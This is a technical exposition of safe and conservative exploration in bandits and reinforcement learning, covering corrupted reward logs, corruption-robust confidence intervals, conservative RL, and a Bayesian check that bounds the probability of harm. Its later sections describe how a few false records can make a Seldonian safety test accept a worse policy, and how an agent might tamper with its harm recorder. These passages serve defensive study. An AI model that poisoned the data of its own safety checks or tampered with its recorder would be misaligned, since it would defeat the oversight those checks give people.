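A learner can stay close to the floor and still keep choosing the wrong page. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021), Fan and Glynn studied algorithms designed to minimize expected regret, including KL-UCB, a refined version of the optimistic rule. Even when the model is right, the probability that such an algorithm plays a worse action more than x times is roughly 1/x. This usually happens because the best action gives a few poor rewards at the start, and the algorithm then rarely goes back to it.

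If σ is wrong, this becomes much more likely. With two actions and normal noise, Fan and Glynn prove that the probability falls only like

> x^(−r), where r = (assumed variance)/(true variance).

If the true σ is 1 and the engineer enters 0.5, r is one quarter. Ignoring constants, the chance of playing the worse action more than 1,000 times rises from 0.1% to 18%. The expected number of plays of the worse action then grows at least nearly as fast as T^(3/4), whereas with the correct σ it would grow as ln T.

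Rewards that come in streaks have the same effect, even if σ is right. When rewards follow a simple normal process with a correlation of 0.5 between successive rewards, r is at most one third. Such streaks affect the floor itself as a larger σ would (1.7 times larger here), so the hidden shortfall still grows like √T.

Fan and Glynn fix this by exploring more than the theory of expected regret recommends. Multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b also multiplies r by 1 + b, so four times as much exploration offsets an assumed variance that is a quarter of the true one. They also prove that expected regret must rise by the same factor to get a lighter tail.

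### A log that counts clicks nobody made

Errors in the log itself don't cancel out. Suppose the tracking script fails for half of the visitors to a new page and records a click for each of them. If the page's true mean is 0.2, its recorded mean is 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.6. The learner can't distinguish this page from the good page in the earlier example, so it behaves the same way.

At first the wide interval protects the company. Each play removes 0.25 from the true budget, but while the page's lower bound is below 0.2, the check requires enough baseline rounds to offset that loss. The lower bound rises above 0.2 after 244 plays. The 245th play, which follows 1,224 baseline rounds, breaks the running constraint.

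| Visitors so far | Visitors to the new page | Budget according to the log | True budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 965 | 100 | 58 | 18 |
| 1,469 | 245 | 98 | −0.05 |
| 2,088 | 620 | 166 | −82 |
| 10,000 | 8,532 | 1,353 | −2,060 |

After the 245th play, the learner returns to the baseline 244 more times, which adds only 12 clicks to the budget. From about the 2,090th visitor on, everyone sees the bad page, and the company loses 0.25 clicks per visitor relative to the floor. More data makes this worse because it narrows the interval around the wrong value. With σ = 0.5, which is also valid for clicks, the learner breaks the constraint as early as the 47th play, after 232 baseline rounds.

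The learner can't discover the error from its own log. The company could, by comparing the log with the money it actually receives.

A baseline value that is too low also leads to a loss in every round. Suppose Zonlex enters 0.4 from an old measurement, while the old page now earns 0.5. The floor should rise by 0.45 per visitor, but the check raises it by only 0.36. A new page with mean 0.42 looks better than the old one, so the learner settles on it, and the true budget falls by 0.03 with each play. In the same idealised setting as before, where sample means equal recorded means, the learner first plays about 5,860 baseline rounds, which delay the violation until about the 15,600th visitor. After 100,000 visitors, the company is about 2,530 clicks below the floor.

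### Why a linear model may not correct itself

With separate intervals, the estimate of past income is tied to the recorded total, so changing means do little harm to the budget. A linear model instead estimates past income from its fitted weights, and this estimate can differ from the recorded total.

Suppose each page has a single feature φ and a mean of θφ clicks per visitor. The first 1,000 visitors see pages with φ = 1 while θ is 0.8. Then θ falls to 0.4, and the next 1,000 visitors see pages with φ = 0.5. The log contains 800 + 200 = 1,000 clicks. Least squares gives θ = 0.72, so the model's estimate of past income is 0.72 · 1,500 = 1,080 clicks, which is 80 too high. With ten times as many visitors in each period, the estimate is 800 too high. The margin grows only like the square root of the number of visitors, so it eventually becomes too small to cover the error.

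Including a constant feature, which has the value 1 for every page, largely prevents this. Least squares then makes the fitted total equal the recorded total, apart from a small effect of the constant c that keeps the matrix V invertible. This helps even if the model has the wrong shape. In the earlier example where a new headline and a new picture clash, all four estimates are wrong by 0.075, but they add up to 1.90, the same as the true means. A check on the running total would therefore be nearly right, though a per-action check would still misjudge each page.

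The cancellation applies to the rounds that the learner used to fit the model. In the basic version of CLUCB, these are the rounds whose income CLUCB needs to estimate. When the baseline's rewards are unknown, Kazerouni and colleagues also use data from the baseline rounds, so an overestimate for new pages can offset an underestimate for the old one. The check in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* avoids this problem because it starts from the rewards received and uses the model only to forecast the next one. Frozen accounts lack this protection because later rewards never change the credit already given.

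### Intervals that allow for corruption

If the number of false records is limited, the learner can allow for them. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) considers an opponent who may change rewards by a total of at most C over the whole run. Without protection, an algorithm that permanently drops actions can lose the best one after an opponent corrupts only about ln T rounds. The remedy is a wider interval. For an action with s tries, the half-width becomes

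> √(ln(2KT/δ)/s) + C/s.

The extra term shrinks faster than the ordinary one, because a fixed amount of corruption matters less as data accumulates. Regret is then of order (ln(KT/δ) + C)/Δᵢ, summed over the worse actions.

The same term would work in Conservative UCB. It is multiplied by the number of tries there, so it subtracts C from each page's credit. If Zonlex allows for 50 false clicks on its one new page, it needs about 1,000 more baseline rounds, because each round adds 0.05.

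This is tolerable for occasional errors but not for the faulty tracking script, which would add more than 3,000 false clicks in 10,000 visits. With C = 4,000, the lower bound would stay at zero for the whole run. The learner would show the new page to one visitor in ten, much like the 10% A/B test the manager wanted to improve on.

*A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the idea to shared models in which the mean is a curved function of a weighted sum. Click probabilities are often modeled this way. The paper adds a term proportional to C to the radius of the confidence set and proves that the set contains the true weights in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee requires a value for C, which can't be calculated from a formula for the noise.

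*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) studies a learner with a limited resource when the corruption level C is unknown. Its algorithm compares a grid of candidate corruption levels using the same history, and the confidence bounds for all valid levels on the grid hold on a single event. The proof handles corruption separately from ordinary statistical error.

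*CRIMED* (2023) considers data in which each observation has a fixed probability of being replaced by an arbitrary value. If no upper bound on this probability is known, no useful confidence interval can stay valid at all times. In the tracking script example, a page with mean 0.6 and a correct log produces the same data as a page with mean 0.2 whose log records a false click for half of its visitors. An interval that is valid in both cases must include both 0.2 and 0.6, however long the run. A learner may still do well if there is little corruption, but it can't prove this from the log.

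### How few false records can mislead a safety test

Corruption does more harm when one record can count many times. This happens when a test evaluates a new policy using only data from the old one. A Seldonian algorithm returns the new policy only if a lower bound on its expected return is at least the old policy's return, and otherwise keeps the old one. The data comes from the old policy, so the test reweights each record by

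> weight = probability of this sequence of actions under the new policy / probability under the old policy.

If the new policy is twice as likely to choose each of ten actions, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how many false records it takes to make such a test accept a worse policy. They used a small grid-world and a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, with 1,500 genuine records each. The new policy's average return was 0.728 compared with 0.797 for the current policy in the grid-world, and 0.145 compared with 0.218 in the diabetes simulator. With plain weights, 49 false records were enough, or 3.2% of the enlarged dataset. With a common variant that divides the weights by their sum, which usually gives more accurate estimates, one false record was enough.

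In the worst case, k false records among n genuine ones raise the estimate by about W · k/(n + k), where W is the largest possible weight. The check subtracts W · √(ln(1/δ)/(2(n + k))) to allow for chance. W cancels when the two terms are compared, so the number of false records needed to outweigh the allowance depends only on n and δ. For n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, that number is 49. This fits the result in both tests, although the two problems have very different weights.

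Their defence, Panacea, caps the weights. The user sets the largest number of false records to allow for and the most those records may raise the lower bound, and Panacea computes the cap. In the diabetes test with normalised weights, the strictest setting increased the number of false records needed from 1 to 65. The cap can also reduce the weight of genuine records, so the test keeps the old policy more often. The guarantee fails if the user underestimates the number of false records, just as the wider bandit intervals fail if C is too small.

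*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of test to training on human feedback. The algorithm chooses a candidate model using one part of the data and tests it on another. If the test fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which is assumed to be safe. The test can be run without knowing the distribution of the data, but the records must come from that distribution, and splitting the data can't remove an error that affects both parts.

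### When the baseline action no longer helps

Every check so far relies on the baseline action to rebuild the budget. This always works in a bandit problem, because past actions don't change what the baseline earns. In reinforcement learning, actions change the state of the world, so they can also change what the baseline earns.

Suppose a new page shows so many pop-up adverts that some regular visitors stop trusting the site. Zonlex goes back to the old page, which now earns 0.4 clicks per visitor instead of 0.5. The floor still rises by 0.45 per visitor, so each baseline round reduces the budget by 0.05. The learner follows the check correctly in every round, yet the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

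Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first analysis of this problem, in which an action can be safe for one step and still lead to states from which the learner can't recover. They define the floor by comparing the expected total reward of the policies the learner actually chose with what the baseline would have earned from the start. Comparing the rewards received would be too strict, because even the best policy can earn little by chance, and comparing long-run averages would be too weak, because a policy may earn very little before it reaches its long-run average.

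Their algorithm, CUCRL2, plays each policy for a stretch of steps. Before each stretch, it uses the data to work out which models of the world are still plausible, and computes a pessimistic value for the proposed policy. The check also subtracts an allowance for starting in a bad state. If a policy earns g per step in the long run, its expected total over t steps is at least

> t · g − span,

where the span is the largest difference that the starting state can make.

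In Garcelon and colleagues' inventory test, a manager decides each month how many items to order for a store that can hold six. The baseline earns 0.565 per step with a span of 0.651, and the best policy earns 0.603. With α = 0.1, the baseline adds 0.0565 per step to the budget, so it makes up for even the worst starting state in about 12 steps. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 70,000 steps. CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint at every α they tried, while the same learner without a check often broke it during the first 15,000 steps.

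The guarantee requires that every policy eventually reaches every state, so it doesn't cover settings where damage can be permanent, such as a broken robot or a customer who never comes back. The bounds also depend on how long the slowest policy takes to get from one state to another, which can be very long. The number of baseline steps may grow like √T, whereas in bandits it hardly grows at all. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this faster growth is unavoidable. If the world resets after a fixed number of steps, the problem is much closer to a bandit, and the number of baseline episodes grows only like ln T.

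The regret proof for CUCRL2 holds only if the algorithm doesn't re-evaluate past policies with new data. In the experiments, the algorithm does re-evaluate them, because this gives a better estimate of the budget.

### Rejecting actions by their probability of harm

When damage could be permanent, each action needs to be checked. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that limits the probability of harm. It considers several theories of the world that are all compatible with the data, assuming that one is right but nobody knows which. If only a few theories correctly predict harm, averaging all the predictions can hide the danger. Using the highest predicted probability of harm instead gives an upper limit on the true probability, because one of the theories is right.

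Taking every conceivable theory seriously would block almost everything, so the method keeps only the plausible ones. It starts with a prior, a weight for each theory before any data, and updates the weights using Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories by their updated weight, and keeps a theory if

> its weight ≥ q · (its own weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it),

for some cut-off q. The check rejects an action if any remaining theory gives it a probability of harm above a threshold.

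The guarantee resembles the validity event. Suppose one of the theories is true and has prior weight w. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its updated weight never falls below δ · w. This is because the inverse of the weight doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If q is smaller than δ · w, the true theory always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the bound on harm holds for all actions in all rounds, even if the learner's choices affect the data.

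One test of the check used a ten-action bandit that "explodes" if a reward exceeds a limit. The true reward function was one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, so w was 1/1,024. With δ = 0.05, q must be below 0.00005. When q was small, the check rejected almost every action, and the learner earned little reward. When q was near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

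The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk also adds up over time. With a threshold of 0.1, even a check that used each action's true risk would allow up to a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 rounds. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a threshold of about 0.002.

A faulty record of harm causes the same problem as the faulty tracking script. While the recorder works, the theories "this causes harm" and "this causes recorded harm" make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first. If the recorder fails, the data will favour the second. But if q is small enough, both theories are still in the set before the first failure. A check that counts tampering with the recorder as harm could then reject the action that would tamper with it.

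All of this requires the prior to give the true theory some weight. If the truth isn't among the theories, the proof doesn't limit the probability of harm, and the theories that remain may all be wrong in the same direction. Even when the truth is included, someone has to choose q without knowing w. This was easy in the experiment because all candidates had the same weight. If the theories were computer programs and each extra bit of length halved the prior weight, a true theory of 100 bits would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. The check would then have to keep almost every theory that the data hadn't ruled out, and it would reject an action if even one of them predicted harm.
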